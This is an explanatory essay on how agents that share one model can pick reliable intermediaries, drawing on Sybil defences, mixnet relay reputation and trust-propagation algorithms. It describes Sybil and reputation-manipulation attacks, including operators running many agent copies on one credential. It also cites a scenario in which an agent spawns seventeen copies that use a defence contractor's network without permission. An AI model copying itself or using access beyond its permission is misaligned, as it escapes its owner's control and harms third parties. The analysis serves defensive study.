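# Choosing reliable intermediaries among AI agents that share one model: what reputation and Sybil defences from anonymity networks can do

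## Intermediaries, fake identities and copies of one model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and tries again. Agents have begun to hand parts of their work to other agents, including some that belong to people their own users have never dealt with, so they must choose among strangers. Designers of anonymity networks, which send a message through several volunteers' machines so that no single machine links sender to recipient, have faced that choice for decades, as have researchers who study how one attacker can pose as many participants. These two groups developed reputation scores, chains of vouching and limits on fake identities. But many AI agents with different owners may run the same model, a complication that these methods did not have to deal with.

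Suppose a small importer asks its agent to get a supply contract translated and summarised. The agent finds fifty translation agents in a public directory, each with its own name, owner and ratings. It knows none of them. It picks one with good ratings and sends the contract to a second as a precaution. The two summaries agree, and the importer signs.

The directory doesn't list which model each agent runs, and forty of the fifty run the same one. These forty share the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to any input. Two agents drawn at random from the fifty will both come from the forty about 64 per cent of the time. In a random panel of three, the forty will supply a majority about 90 per cent of the time. If their model tends to misread a certain kind of termination clause, the second opinion will often repeat the mistake in the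 first, even though nobody has cheated.

### Why delegation runs on reputation

An intermediary is an agent or relay that handles a task or message for someone who cannot fully check the work. An importer that has an agent summarise a foreign-language document could check the summary by hiring a human translator, but then it would hardly need the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sorts tasks by how hard it is to validate the result. A program can check a mathematical proof, so it hardly matters whether the proof's producer is trustworthy. Open-ended research has no such test, so the delegator needs either a worker it can trust or expensive oversight.

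Chains of delegation make work harder to check. If agent A hires B and B hires C, then A has no contract with C, and B may prefer not to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that A should monitor how well B monitors C, with signed reports passed up the chain. This helps only if A has good reason to trust B's checking. Some errors also surface long after everyone has accepted the work.

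Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the job at hand. An agent with a good reputation may still fall short of the threshold for a risky task. Reputation can also be misleading, because an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy work.

Often the delegator has no history with a candidate and must rely on what others report. Trust propagation means computing trust in a stranger from the links that lead to it through a trust graph, a network whose nodes are identities and whose links record that one identity vouches for or has rated another. If the importer trusts a shipping agent, and the shipping agent has rated a translator highly, the importer can place some trust in the translator. The translator looks like a safer choice when more paths lead to it, but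 the extra paths add assurance only if they really are separate.

### One party behind many names

Intermediaries that seem separate may not be, and the best-known cause is the Sybil attack, in which one party creates several identities and passes them off as independent. The name comes from a book about a patient with sixteen personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), the standard analysis, distinguishes an entity, the machine or party at the other end of a connection, from an identity, the name or key under which it appears. A user on the network sees only identities. If she stores a file with three of them to guard against losing one, and all three belong to the same entity, she is no safer than if she had used only one.

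Douceur argues that identities can directly prove they are distinct only by performing a task that one entity could not perform alone, such as solving several computational puzzles within a time limit. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the puzzles are not sent to everyone at the same time, computing power no longer limits the number of fake identities, because the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another.

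Requiring accepted members to vouch for newcomers does not prevent Sybil attacks. Under a rule that admits any newcomer with ten vouchers, an attacker who already holds ten accepted identities can admit as many fakes as it likes. A much weaker attacker can exploit the same rule if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, it can divide them into 100 groups of ten and present a different identity to each group in turn. It then has 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest members. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

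Older distributed systems avoided the problem because they were closed. Yu, in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011), gives the example of an airline reservation network, where an administrator has to add each machine. Open systems let anyone join, which undermines the assumption behind most fault-tolerant designs that only a limited fraction of participants misbehave. Simple barriers stop only casual attackers. When Yu wrote, an attacker could get a thousand CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out, solved for a few dollars. Allowing one account per internet address shuts out honest people who share an address, and doesn't stop an attacker who controls a block of addresses. Tying accounts to real people works better, but it requires private information such as credit card numbers.

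AI agents make fake identities even easier to create, because an operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent) needs only computing power, not willing human accomplices. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how one registered agent could run as hundreds of instances at once, all presenting the same valid credential, to inflate its weight in a vote or a reputation system.

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents far outnumbered their owners. The security company Wiz found the site's database exposed, and its report *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) counts 1.5 million registered agents and only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit the rate of registration and could not verify that an "agent" was an AI. These figures do not show how many owners passed their agents off as unrelated, which would make those agents Sybils,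 and visitors to the site could not tell either.

### What copies share

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model, which plans and reasons; a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back; and a scaffold, which supplies tools, memory and other services. Prompts, the instructions given to the model, also shape its behaviour. Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which most of this is visible as ordinary text files. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) lists SOUL.md and AGENTS.md among the files an owner uses to configure the agent, and MEMORY.md for what it should retain. The framework runs on top of one or more commercial models.

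Here, a copy is an agent that runs the same weights as another agent, regardless of who operates it or whether it is honest. Copies share the knowledge, gaps in knowledge, and habits of reading and reasoning that training put into the weights. Everything else can differ, including their tools, prompts and interaction histories, and these differences can change how they behave. For example, a translation agent with a legal dictionary may correctly translate a clause that its copy without one gets wrong. How much of an agent's error comes from the weights and how much from these other factors is an empirical question.

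Some copies are more alike than others. Instances that an operator starts from one specification also share a prompt and tools. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw can then recur identically across a whole population, which has no counterpart in a workforce of people who think independently. Agents of one model lineage are more loosely related, with weights that are the same or derive from the same base model.

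### Identities, operators and models

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a 2030 scenario in which a user's agent starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and the group ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The group could be counted as one AI or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues, who are lawyers and a philosopher interested in liability, want a way of counting that establishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity separates the AI agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one.

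Someone choosing an intermediary has a different need, which is to know how many separate sources of error are on offer. It helps to keep three counts apart:

- identities, the names, keys or accounts under which agents act and collect reputations;
- operators, the people or organisations that run them;
- models, the distinct sets of weights.

The importer's directory lists fifty identities, with fifty operators and at most eleven models. Moltbook had 1.5 million identities and about 17,000 operators. An outsider could not count its models because the configuration files were stored on the owners' private machines.

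Two agents can share an operator, a model, both or neither, and all four cases occur or are easy to imagine. Two of the examples below come from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty prominent agents.

| | One model | Many models |
|---|---|---|
| **One operator** | One user's agent and its seventeen copies, in the story by Arbel and colleagues | AI Village, a public experiment in which a single organisation runs agents from several AI companies, described by Reid and colleagues |
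| **Many operators** | Businesses that build agents with HubSpot Breeze, which supports only OpenAI's models, according to Staufer and colleagues | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each running agents on its own models, also in the index |

The HubSpot example is approximate, since OpenAI offers several models and two businesses' agents may not run on the same weights. The same caution applies to the broader finding by Staufer and colleagues that almost all thirty agents in the index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This finding is strong evidence that many operators depend on few developers, but weaker evidence about how many agents are exact copies.

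In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as several independent ones. Someone who runs four different models under unrelated names is carrying out a Sybil attack, even if the models rarely make the same mistake. Forty firms that license the same model and each register once under their own names are not, though their agents may fail together. Tomašev and colleagues therefore list Sybil attacks and "cognitive monoculture", over-dependence on a few underlying models, as separate threats. The two can coincide, as when one operator floods a directory with copies of a single agent.

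A remedy for either problem, fake identities or copies of one model, can miss the other entirely. The controls that Reid and colleagues list against Sybil attacks include a limit of one root credential per person, with every agent bound to the person behind it. Such a registry would expose an operator with forty names, but it would also admit the forty honest translators, because each has a different owner.

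*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that schemes for proving that an account belongs to a unique human do not work for software that anyone can easily copy. It suggests that uniqueness for agents might rest instead on model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits of money. A fingerprint is a measurable trait that reveals which model an agent runs. A registry that relied on fingerprints alone would count forty honest firms using the same model as one participant, and one attacker using four models as four.

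### Errors that coincide

If two translators each misread ten contracts out of a hundred and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one contract, and comparing their work will expose about nine of the first translator's ten mistakes. If they misread the same ten contracts in the same way, the comparison will expose none. Real pairs can fall anywhere between these cases. Error correlation measures how far two agents err on the same cases beyond what chance would produce, from 0 when their errors are independent to 1 when they always err together. Two translators who misread six of the same contracts, out of ten each, have a correlation a little above one half.

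In all of these pairs, each translator gets ninety right and ten wrong, so a reputation score built from each agent's own successes and failures will be the same whether the pair is useful as a check or worthless. The difference shows up only when someone compares the two agents case by case, and ordinary ratings do not record that comparison. A shared failure also looks to an overseer just like successful confirmation, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains, because several agents are confident of the same answer and none raises an alarm.

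Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, connects this problem to Douceur's. An ordinary Sybil attack multiplies identities, but an "epistemic Sybil" is a report that seems to add evidence while adding no information to the reports already received. It can come from an attacker or from an honest agent that repeats what others have said. Bara tested the effect with a language-model agent that read synthetic documents and reported on them, and a simple method that combined the reports as though they were independent. When the number of reports rose from 1 to 32 while the underlying evidence stayed the same, the share of cases in which the method's stated range contained the true value fell from 94 per cent to 26 per cent. The overconfidence disappeared when the added reports drew on more separate pieces of evidence, even though the same model read them all. The importer's translators all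 read the same contract, so their reports lack this separate evidence.

Vouching has the same problem. When one copy reviews another's summary and rates it correct, the rating may be sincere and still carry little information, because the reviewer is prone to miss what the author missed. A trust graph full of such ratings contains no fake identities for a Sybil defence to find. No published experiment appears to have run trust propagation on a population of known copies. Working out which methods for choosing relays still work when many identities share one model therefore depends partly on examining where each method assumes that different identities make different mistakes.

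## How anonymity networks built reputations for relays

A remailer is a relay that forwards email without revealing who sent it. The more secure kind, a mix, collects encrypted messages, removes one layer of encryption from each, strips out whatever identifies the sender, shuffles the batch and sends the messages on. Someone who watches all its traffic can't tell which incoming message became which outgoing one. Senders usually route a message through several mixes in turn.

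*A Reputation System to Increase MIX-net Reliability* (Dingledine, Freedman and colleagues, 2001) described a remailer network so unreliable that people sent the same message two or three times in the hope that one copy would arrive. This unreliability weakens privacy, because each extra copy gives an eavesdropper more to analyse, and when users give up on the network, those who remain have fewer others to hide among. An attacker can also cause the failures on purpose. *Denial of service or denial of security?* (Borisov, Danezis and colleagues, 2007) showed that disrupting delivery forces senders to retransmit, and each new attempt is another chance to attack the message.

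Users could already consult web pages of statistics, whose owners regularly contacted each remailer and sent test messages through it. But users had to trust whoever ran the page, and the figures often measured whether a machine was switched on, which is a poor guide to whether it delivers mail. The 2001 design replaces these reports with evidence of failure that anyone can check.

### Receipts and witnesses

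Suppose Alice sends a message to Bob through relays 1, 2 and 3. She encrypts it in layers, starting from the inside:

M₁ = E₁(relay 2, E₂(relay 3, E₃(Bob, E_Bob(text))))

Here E₁ means encryption with relay 1's public key and a random number Alice chose, and so on for the other relays. Each relay can decrypt only its own layer, which contains the next address and a smaller encrypted packet. The message then travels as follows.

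1. Relay 1 signs a receipt for the packet. It has until the end of the next time period to pass the contents on.
2. It opens its layer and sends the rest to relay 2, which should sign a receipt in turn.
3. If no receipt has come back shortly before the deadline, relay 1 asks several witnesses to try delivering the packet to relay 2. Each witness either gets a receipt and hands it over, or signs a statement that relay 2 did not respond.

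The witnesses are there because a missing receipt could mean either that relay 1 never sent the packet or that relay 2 refused to sign. With witnesses, an honest relay 1 can always show either a receipt or a set of signed statements.

Bob's software sends Alice a receipt through the network, so she notices if a message goes missing. She then questions the relays along the path. Suppose relay 1 has a receipt from relay 2, but relay 2 can't show that it passed the message on. Alice takes that receipt to a third party, along with the packet that relay 2 should have sent. She knows what that packet looked like because she built every layer. The third party encrypts it again with relay 2's public key and Alice's random number, and checks that the result matches the packet named on the receipt. It then asks relay 2 for evidence. If relay 2 has neither a receipt from relay 3 nor statements from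 witnesses, it failed.

Alice can't use this procedure to frame relay 2, because she would need its signed receipt for a packet it never got. If one attacker runs relays 2 and 3, relay 3 can sign a false receipt to clear relay 2, but Alice can then use that receipt against relay 3. The attacker can only choose which of the two is blamed.

Witnesses see only what an eavesdropper would see, so they can't break anyone's anonymity, but they are the weak point because they can falsely report that a relay failed. Dingledine and colleagues therefore suggest a core group of widely trusted witnesses. A failure would count only if some minimum number of them agreed.

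### Why successes and failures must both count

Scorers, who run public databases of relay performance, collect these proofs of failure. But a score based only on failures would give a perfect rating to a relay that nobody had used, and an attacker could exploit this by repeatedly adding new, unreliable relays. An attacker could also exploit a score based only on successes, by sending itself thousands of messages through its own relays and reporting that they all arrived.

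In the 2001 design, users report failures with proof, and the scorers record successes by sending test messages themselves. Alice's software considers only relays that have passed some minimum number of recent tests, and among these it favours the ones with the fewest proven failures. Old ratings expire, so a relay's reputation depends on its recent performance.

Test messages must look like real ones, or a dishonest relay can handle the tests correctly and drop everything else. Dingledine and colleagues did not fully solve this problem for the first and last relays on a path, because those relays can sometimes guess that a message comes straight from its sender or is about to reach its recipient.

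They also calculated how much such a system could help under simple assumptions. If q of the network's m relays are bad, and a bad relay drops each message with probability b, a message sent through k randomly chosen relays survives with probability (1 − bq/m)^k. If 20 of 100 relays are bad, each bad relay drops half its messages, and the path has four relays, the chance of survival is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the scorers test each relay three times and senders avoid any that fails a test, a bad relay has a one-in-eight chance of remaining in use. About 2.5 of the 20 bad relays then remain in a pool of 82.5, and the chance of survival rises to about 94 per cent.

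The model assumes that good relays never fail and that bad ones don't change their behaviour when watched. The 2001 paper concedes that the system's effect against an active adversary is unclear. The model also assumes that a bad relay fails at random, so each new test is a fresh chance to catch it. This assumption matters for AI agents, because tests are much less informative about an agent that always misreads one kind of clause and gets everything else right. Only a test containing that kind of clause can catch it.

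### Fixed paths and shared scores

The witnesses were a bottleneck, because everyone had to trust them and every disputed delivery had to go through them. A year later, Dingledine and Syverson's *Reliable MIX Cascade Networks through Reputation* replaced these separate witnesses with the relays themselves. It organised relays into cascades, which are fixed paths that many messages share, so each relay could act as a witness for its own cascade.

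The network rebuilds its cascades regularly, for instance once a day. Each relay submits a random number in sealed form, and the relays open their numbers only after all of them are in. The combined numbers determine where each relay goes, and nobody can predict the result as long as at least one number is truly unpredictable. A relay can't spoil the draw by refusing to open its number, because the server that runs the draw can break the seal with a known amount of computation. The draw reassigns all relays, including those in cascades that worked. Otherwise the reliable relays would end up grouped together, and a good newcomer, stuck with unreliable partners, would struggle to build a reputation.

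Any member can declare that its cascade has failed. Every member gains one point if nobody does and loses one if somebody does. The member that raised the alarm also loses a point, which discourages false alarms, and penalizing everyone avoids having to work out who was at fault.

The members of a cascade check that it works by sending test messages through it. In a cascade of four, each member accepts a quarter of the incoming messages and passes them to the first relay, adding test messages that look like all the others. If a test message doesn't come out of the last relay, the member that sent it declares a failure. A user whose message has vanished can also show the members how it should have decrypted at each step, and one honest member is enough to declare a failure on that evidence.

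All this would be useless if an attacker could flood the network with its own relays, so existing members must first vouch for newcomers through a web of trust. Dingledine and Syverson borrow the method of Advogato, an online community, in which the limit on fake identities admitted depends on how many honest members the attacker fools, not on how many identities it creates. Members vouch that the newcomer is a real person with good intentions. They aren't asked to judge performance, because an attacker can easily fake it by running good machines for a while, and the points will track it anyway. Dingledine and Syverson call the web of trust perhaps the most critical assumption of their system.

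### Creeping death

Shared scores created a new attack. If a bad relay in a cascade with three good ones makes the cascade fail, all four lose a point, so the attacker loses one point and the other operators lose three. The bad relay doesn't overtake its three partners, but if the attack is repeated often enough, the attacker's other relays do. Dingledine and Syverson named this "creeping death" after seeing it happen in their simulations.

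Sabotaging a cascade improves the attacker's average position only when its share of the cascade is smaller than its share of the network. If the attacker owns 30 relays out of 100, sabotaging a cascade that contains one of them lowers the average score of its own relays by 0.033 points and that of the honest relays by 0.043, so its relative position improves. If it owns 20, the averages fall by 0.05 and 0.0375, and its relative position worsens, although it can still lower the scores of particular rivals.

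Bad relays can also gain an advantage without sabotage. Consider cascades of two, where a failure always lowers both relays' scores equally. Two bad relays will never report a failure, even if they have stopped forwarding mail, while two honest relays will sometimes fail and report it. Suppose a fifth of all relays are bad, and every cascade with at least one honest member fails one day in ten. After 100 days an honest relay will have about 80 points and a bad one about 84. Penalising repeated failures more heavily would widen that gap, because honest relays have more failures on record.

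Later designs have reduced the problem in networks where messages don't follow fixed paths. *Decentralized Reliability Estimation for Low-Latency Mixnets* (Diaz, Halpin and Kiayias, 2024) proposes hiding test packets in ordinary traffic and revealing them afterwards, so that anyone can count how many were lost between each pair of relays. If one relay in a pair also does badly on most of its other connections, it takes all the blame for the losses between them. Otherwise the two relays split the blame. In 510 simulations, with attackers making up as much as 40 per cent of the relays in two layers of the network, the attackers lost about as much reputation in total as they took from their targets. This sometimes didn't hold when there were many attackers and some honest relays were also unreliable. The method works only if most of an honest relay's neighbours are honest, and it can't work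 in a cascade, where a relay has only one neighbour on each side and so has no other connections to compare.

*Analysis and Attacks on the Reputation System of Nym* (Cao and Green, 2026) shows that attacks on relay reputations remain practical. Nym pays relay operators in cryptocurrency and chooses relays by their financial deposits and measured performance. The paper describes it as the first widely deployed network to put two decades of this research into practice. Nym's monitor could not identify which relay on a test path had dropped a packet, so an attacker could use cheap relays to lower the scores of established ones. In simulations, this made dominating the set of relays in use more than 99 per cent cheaper than making large enough deposits. Nym's developers acknowledged the attack and began work on a different monitor.

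### How large a pool to draw from

Dingledine and Syverson assumed that creeping death would succeed and asked how to build cascades that would still be safe for anonymity. Drawing relays at random from the whole network gives an attacker the least control over a path, but it ignores reputation. Service is better if relays are drawn only from the top of the ranking, but a patient attacker will have put its relays there. Their compromise is to draw at random from a pool of the highest-ranked relays that is large enough to dilute the bad ones.

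Let p be the fraction of all relays that are bad, and r the fraction of the network that the pool contains. In the worst case every bad relay has crept into the pool, where bad relays then make up p/r of the total. A cascade has l relays, and a user can chain c cascades together, so a path has lc relays. The attacker can trace a message if it owns all of them, which happens with probability (p/r)^(lc). Setting this equal to s, the risk that users are willing to accept, and solving for r gives

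r = p / s^(1/(lc))

In the paper's example, 20 per cent of relays are bad, each cascade has four relays, and users chain three cascades. They accept a one in 100,000 chance that all twelve relays on a path are bad. The twelfth root of 0.00001 is about 0.383, and 0.2 divided by 0.383 is 0.522, so the first cascade must come from a pool containing the top 52.2 per cent of the ranking. After each cascade is drawn, the next-highest relays refill the pool.

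The rule also shows when the scheme can't work. If 40 per cent of relays are bad, r is 1.04, and no pool is large enough. The same happens if users in the original example don't chain cascades, because even a draw from the whole network would produce an entirely bad path one time in 625. As r approaches 1, reputation hardly affects the choice, because nearly every relay is in the pool.

The exponent lc comes from multiplying the chances of separate random draws. This is valid even though the bad relays are working together, because the rule concerns only how often bad relays are drawn, and a random seed determines the draw. The result slightly overstates the risk, since picking one bad relay leaves fewer to pick. Multiplying in this way would be wrong for the chance that twelve relays, once chosen, all make the same mistake.

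### What a score can be based on

In *Reputation in P2P Anonymity Systems* (2003), Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson looked back on these attempts. They had found that each time, before they could add reputation to a network, they had to redesign it so that somebody could verify what a relay had done. The 2001 system needed receipts and witnesses, and the 2002 system needed new procedures for getting messages into and out of a cascade.

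In Free Haven, an anonymous publishing system, servers store pieces of one another's documents under contracts for a fixed period. A server's reputation limits how much it can ask others to store. The limit is the amount it has already stored successfully for them, so it rises with each completed contract. A server that cheats can therefore take at most as much as it has contributed, which means at least half of its work is useful.

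It was hard to tell which server had cheated. Servers could trade pieces of documents, so a signed contract did not prove that the server that signed it had lost the piece. The designers considered having pieces of a document monitor each other and broadcast a report if one disappeared, but other servers would still have to decide whether to believe the report. They also considered having each server rely only on its own experience, but then a dishonest newcomer could cheat every server once. The problem was still open in 2003, and Dingledine and colleagues thought the most promising solution was to start again with verification in mind.

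A credit limit of this kind also protects a client less against copies than against cheats, because it only caps the loss through any one identity. If a client spreads its work among forty copies that have each earned a limit, and they all mishandle the same kind of clause in the same week, the client can lose up to the sum of the forty limits.

The 2003 paper also discusses attackers who want to read traffic, not disrupt it. Such an attacker does best by running excellent relays, perhaps while knocking out competitors, because a good reputation brings it more messages. The usual performance measures can't distinguish it from an honest operator. Even honest scores record only results, so in the 2001 design a relay that collapses under a flood of junk traffic loses reputation no matter who sent the flood.

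### Receipts for the work of agents

Some tasks given to AI agents produce something close to a receipt. If an agent pays an invoice, books a freight slot or passes a file to another agent, the other party can sign a confirmation. For software, passing a fixed set of tests provides similar evidence, but only about what the tests check. The 2001 design would need little change for tasks like these.

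With a translated contract, the translator can sign for receiving the document and the importer can sign for receiving the summary, but neither signature shows that the summary is right. Alice could prove that a relay had failed because she could work out exactly what it should have sent, but the importer can't work out exactly what the summary should say.

Test jobs are the nearest substitute. A scorer could send out contracts for which it already has a reliable translation, disguised as ordinary work. Suppose the forty copies in the importer's directory all misread a clause that occurs in one contract in fifty, and the scorer sends each copy fifty different contracts. Each copy has about a 36 per cent chance of receiving no contract with that clause. About fifteen of the forty will therefore have no failures, and a client that favours agents with the fewest failures will choose from these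 fifteen, although they are no better than the other twenty-five. The scorer has in effect tested one translator on 2,000 contracts and found about forty failures, all on the same clause. It can detect this shared fault only if it knows which agents share a model and pools their results.

Shared scores do more harm, because they can produce creeping death among honest agents. Suppose the directory assigns each job to two translators at random, gives both a point if they agree and takes a point from both if they don't. Every translator is wrong on 10 per cent of jobs. In the extreme case, the forty copies always make the same mistakes, while the other ten agents run different models and err independently. Two copies will never disagree, but two different models will disagree on about 18 per cent of jobs. Over 100 jobs, each copy will gain about 93 points and each of the other agents about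 64. These figures follow from assumed error rates, not an experiment, but the same mechanism favoured pairs of bad relays in the 2002 cascades. A pair that never reports a failure gains reputation, and two copies can fail to report one because neither detects it.

The blame rule of Diaz and colleagues would have a similar effect if a directory applied it to disagreements between agents. The directory would blame an agent that disagrees with most of its partners, even when the partners are copies making the same mistake and that agent alone is right.

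Clients also need an intermediary to keep their information confidential, not just to be accurate. A translation agent can deliver perfect summaries for years while sending a copy of every contract to its operator's other customers. Its excellent ratings will lead clients to send it more contracts, which it can also leak.

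## Trust scores computed from who vouches for whom

When nobody can prove what an intermediary did, a client has to rely on others' ratings, some of which may come from fake customers that the intermediary created. If all ratings count equally, anyone can get a top score by opening enough accounts. Trust propagation weights each rating by how much trust the rater deserves, which depends on who has rated the rater. Several of these methods have proven limits on how much trust an attacker can collect.

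### From ratings to scores

The best-known method comes from file-sharing networks, where malicious participants answered almost any request with a decoy file. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed giving each participant a single score based on everyone's experience with it.

Each participant i counts its good and bad downloads from every other participant j. The local rating s_ij is the number of good ones minus the number of bad ones. Participant i then sets any negative ratings to zero and divides the rest by their total:

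c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Every rater now has one unit of trust to share out, so an attacker can't help a friend by reporting a million good downloads. This loses some information, because i gives zero both to a participant it has never dealt with and to one that has cheated it repeatedly.

Suppose the importer's agent has had six good jobs and two bad ones from a shipping agent, and twelve good jobs from a customs agent. Subtracting bad jobs from good ones gives local ratings of 4 and 12, and dividing each by their sum gives trust values of 0.25 and 0.75. The importer has never used translators X and Y, but the shipping agent gives all its trust to X, and the customs agent gives a third to X and two thirds to Y. Each translator's score is the sum of these shares, weighted by the importer's trust in the agent giving them. X scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.5, and Y scores 0.75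 × ⅔ = 0.5.

This calculation covers only the acquaintances of acquaintances. If C is the table of all the values c_ij, each time the importer multiplies its list of scores by the transpose of C, the scores take in one more link. After enough rounds, they settle to the same list whichever participant the calculation started from. This list is the principal eigenvector of the table, which gives the method its name. In a simulated network of 1,000 participants, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

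A group of attackers who rate only one another could still trap trust, since whatever reaches the group never leaves. Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by choosing a few pre-trusted participants, such as the network's founders, and returning a fixed share α of all trust to them in every round:

t(new) = (1 − α) Cᵀ t(old) + α p

Here t is the list of scores, and p divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted participants. In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues found that the method greatly reduced downloads of fake files even when 70 per cent of participants belonged to a malicious group. But the method depends on who is pre-trusted, because a single member of the malicious group among them would undermine the scores.

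The formula also describes a random walk that starts at a pre-trusted participant. At each step, the walker jumps back to a pre-trusted participant with probability α. Otherwise it follows a rating from its current participant i to another participant j, chosen with probability c_ij. A participant's score is the share of time the walker spends there. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, uses the same kind of walk over links, but its restarts can land on any page. Personalised PageRank sends every restart to one evaluator, which gives that evaluator its own set of scores.

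### What a Sybil can gain

Suppose the restart probability α is 0.15, a typical value, and all restarts go to honest participants. Suppose also that a fraction f of the walker's steps go from honest participants to an attacker. If the attacker passes its trust on to others and none of it returns, the attacker's score is f.

The attacker can do better by creating one Sybil and having the two rate only each other. From the attacker, the walker goes to the Sybil with probability 0.85 and then back with probability 0.85. The attacker's score x therefore satisfies

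x = f + 0.85²x, so x = f / (1 − 0.7225) ≈ 3.6f

The Sybil's own score is 0.85x, or about 3.06f. The two together hold about 6.67f, which is f/0.15. No group of Sybils, even a thousand, can hold more than this in total, because a walker that enters the group spends at most 1/0.15 steps there on average before it restarts. To get more, the attacker needs more trust from honest participants. The limit doesn't hold in ordinary PageRank, where every new page receives a share of the restarts, so extra Sybils increase the group's total.

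Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, remove the gain from loops by scoring each participant on the probability that the walker reaches it at least once before the next restart. Sending the walker round a loop after it arrives adds nothing to this score. Sybils can then help only by receiving restarts. If they receive a share r of all restarts, an attacker whose score was v can raise it to at most (1 − r)v + r. An attacker with a score of 0.01 whose Sybils receive a tenth of the restarts can reach 0.109, but if restarts go only to trusted participants, its score stays at 0.01.

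The attacker can still lower other people's scores by withdrawing its ratings of them. Hopcroft and Sheldon show that this never lets it overtake anyone whose score was at least twice its own.

In *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016) combine this measure with restarts at a single evaluator. They prove that an attacker's best strategy is then to drop its ratings of everyone else and create no Sybils, whereas under personalised PageRank the best strategy includes one Sybil in a loop. In simulations with strategic agents, the combined method also separated good agents from bad ones better than the alternatives did.

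### A limit on flow

Dingledine and Syverson borrowed a method for their relay network from Advogato, an online community whose members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. Advogato treated trust as a flow through these certifications. According to C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric*, all trust started from four named users, and the site accepted the accounts that the maximum flow from them could reach.

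Each account has a capacity that shrinks with its distance from the four seeds. An accepted account uses one unit of flow and can pass the rest along its certificates. The maximum-flow calculation finds the routes that get the most accounts accepted.

An attacker can create any number of accounts that certify one another, but flow can reach them only through honest members who have mistakenly certified one of them. If the attacker fools three members, each with a capacity of five, they can pass on at most four units each, so the site will accept at most twelve fake accounts.

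*Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) used network flow to decide which encryption keys to trust, and proved that no such method could resist attack better. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) distinguishes scalar metrics, which assess each candidate separately, from group metrics such as Advogato's, which assess all candidates together. In a group metric, a unit of flow that admits one fake can't be used to admit another.

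*The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* points out a weakness in the bound. Advogato's proof uses the capacities that fooled members have after the attack, not before it. Capacity depends on distance from the seeds, so an attacker with one account close to them can use it to certify fooled members much further out. This brings those members closer to the seeds and lets them pass more flow to the attacker's other accounts. The number of fakes still matters less than whom the attacker fools, but fooling one well-placed member can help the attacker more than the proof suggests.

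### Why a public ranking can't be Sybil-proof

EigenTrust and Advogato both treat some participants as the source of trust. A reputation rule is Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by creating extra identities. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no useful symmetric rule is Sybil-proof, so some asymmetry of this kind is necessary. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves their reputations unchanged, so only the pattern of links matters.

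The proof relies on copying the rating graph. Suppose a directory ranks fifty translators by the ratings they give one another, and an attacker is near the bottom. The attacker creates fifty Sybils, one for each translator, and has them rate one another exactly as the real translators do. The graph now has two identical halves, so a symmetric rule must give the top translator and its Sybil copy the same score. The attacker therefore controls an identity tied for first place without any new ratings from honest participants. Only trivial symmetric rules, such as giving everyone the same score, avoid this problem.

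The result does not always apply to scores specific to one evaluator. The attacker can create a twin of the importer, but the real importer calculates scores starting from itself, and it has no link to the twin's network. A whole community can create a similar asymmetry by starting from pre-trusted participants, as long as everyone accepts the choice of participants.

This protection replaces the single ranking that everybody could consult with a separate calculation for each client. A client that has rated few agents has little information on which to base its scores. Some rules that resist Sybils well are also less useful when nobody is cheating. Earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues found that maximum-flow scores were less informative than PageRank in that case, and Traupman notes that they take a lot of computation.

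### How much a recommendation can pass on

An evaluator still has to decide how much work to do, or how much risk to take, based on someone else's recommendation. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) studies this in networks where participants work for one another without payment and give priority to those who have contributed most. In these networks, nobody outside a transaction can check who did what.

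In one example, a rule ignores reports from participants who are currently competing for the same work, so nobody can profit by lying about their own record. An attacker earns a participant's trust by doing ten units of honest work for it. The attacker then creates three Sybils and reports that each has done ten units of work for the attacker. When the Sybils later ask the participant for work, they look like valuable contributors. The attacker can keep adding Sybils without doing any more work.

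Seuken and Parkes prove that this problem is general. A rule has strong transitive trust if one contributor's recommendation can get work for any number of newcomers. If such a rule also ignores names and unconnected participants, and gives nobody a reason to misreport, an attacker can turn a fixed amount of work into an unlimited amount of free service. If a recommendation needs to help only one newcomer, a rule can prevent unlimited gains by lowering trust in the recommender whenever the participants it recommended receive work. Even then, an attacker can get some work through a Sybil.

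Credit networks avoid the problem by requiring anyone who vouches for a participant to promise to cover that participant's debts, so nobody profits from vouching for their own Sybil. But credit networks depend on people who already trust each other enough to make that promise, and a client choosing among strangers often has no such relationships.

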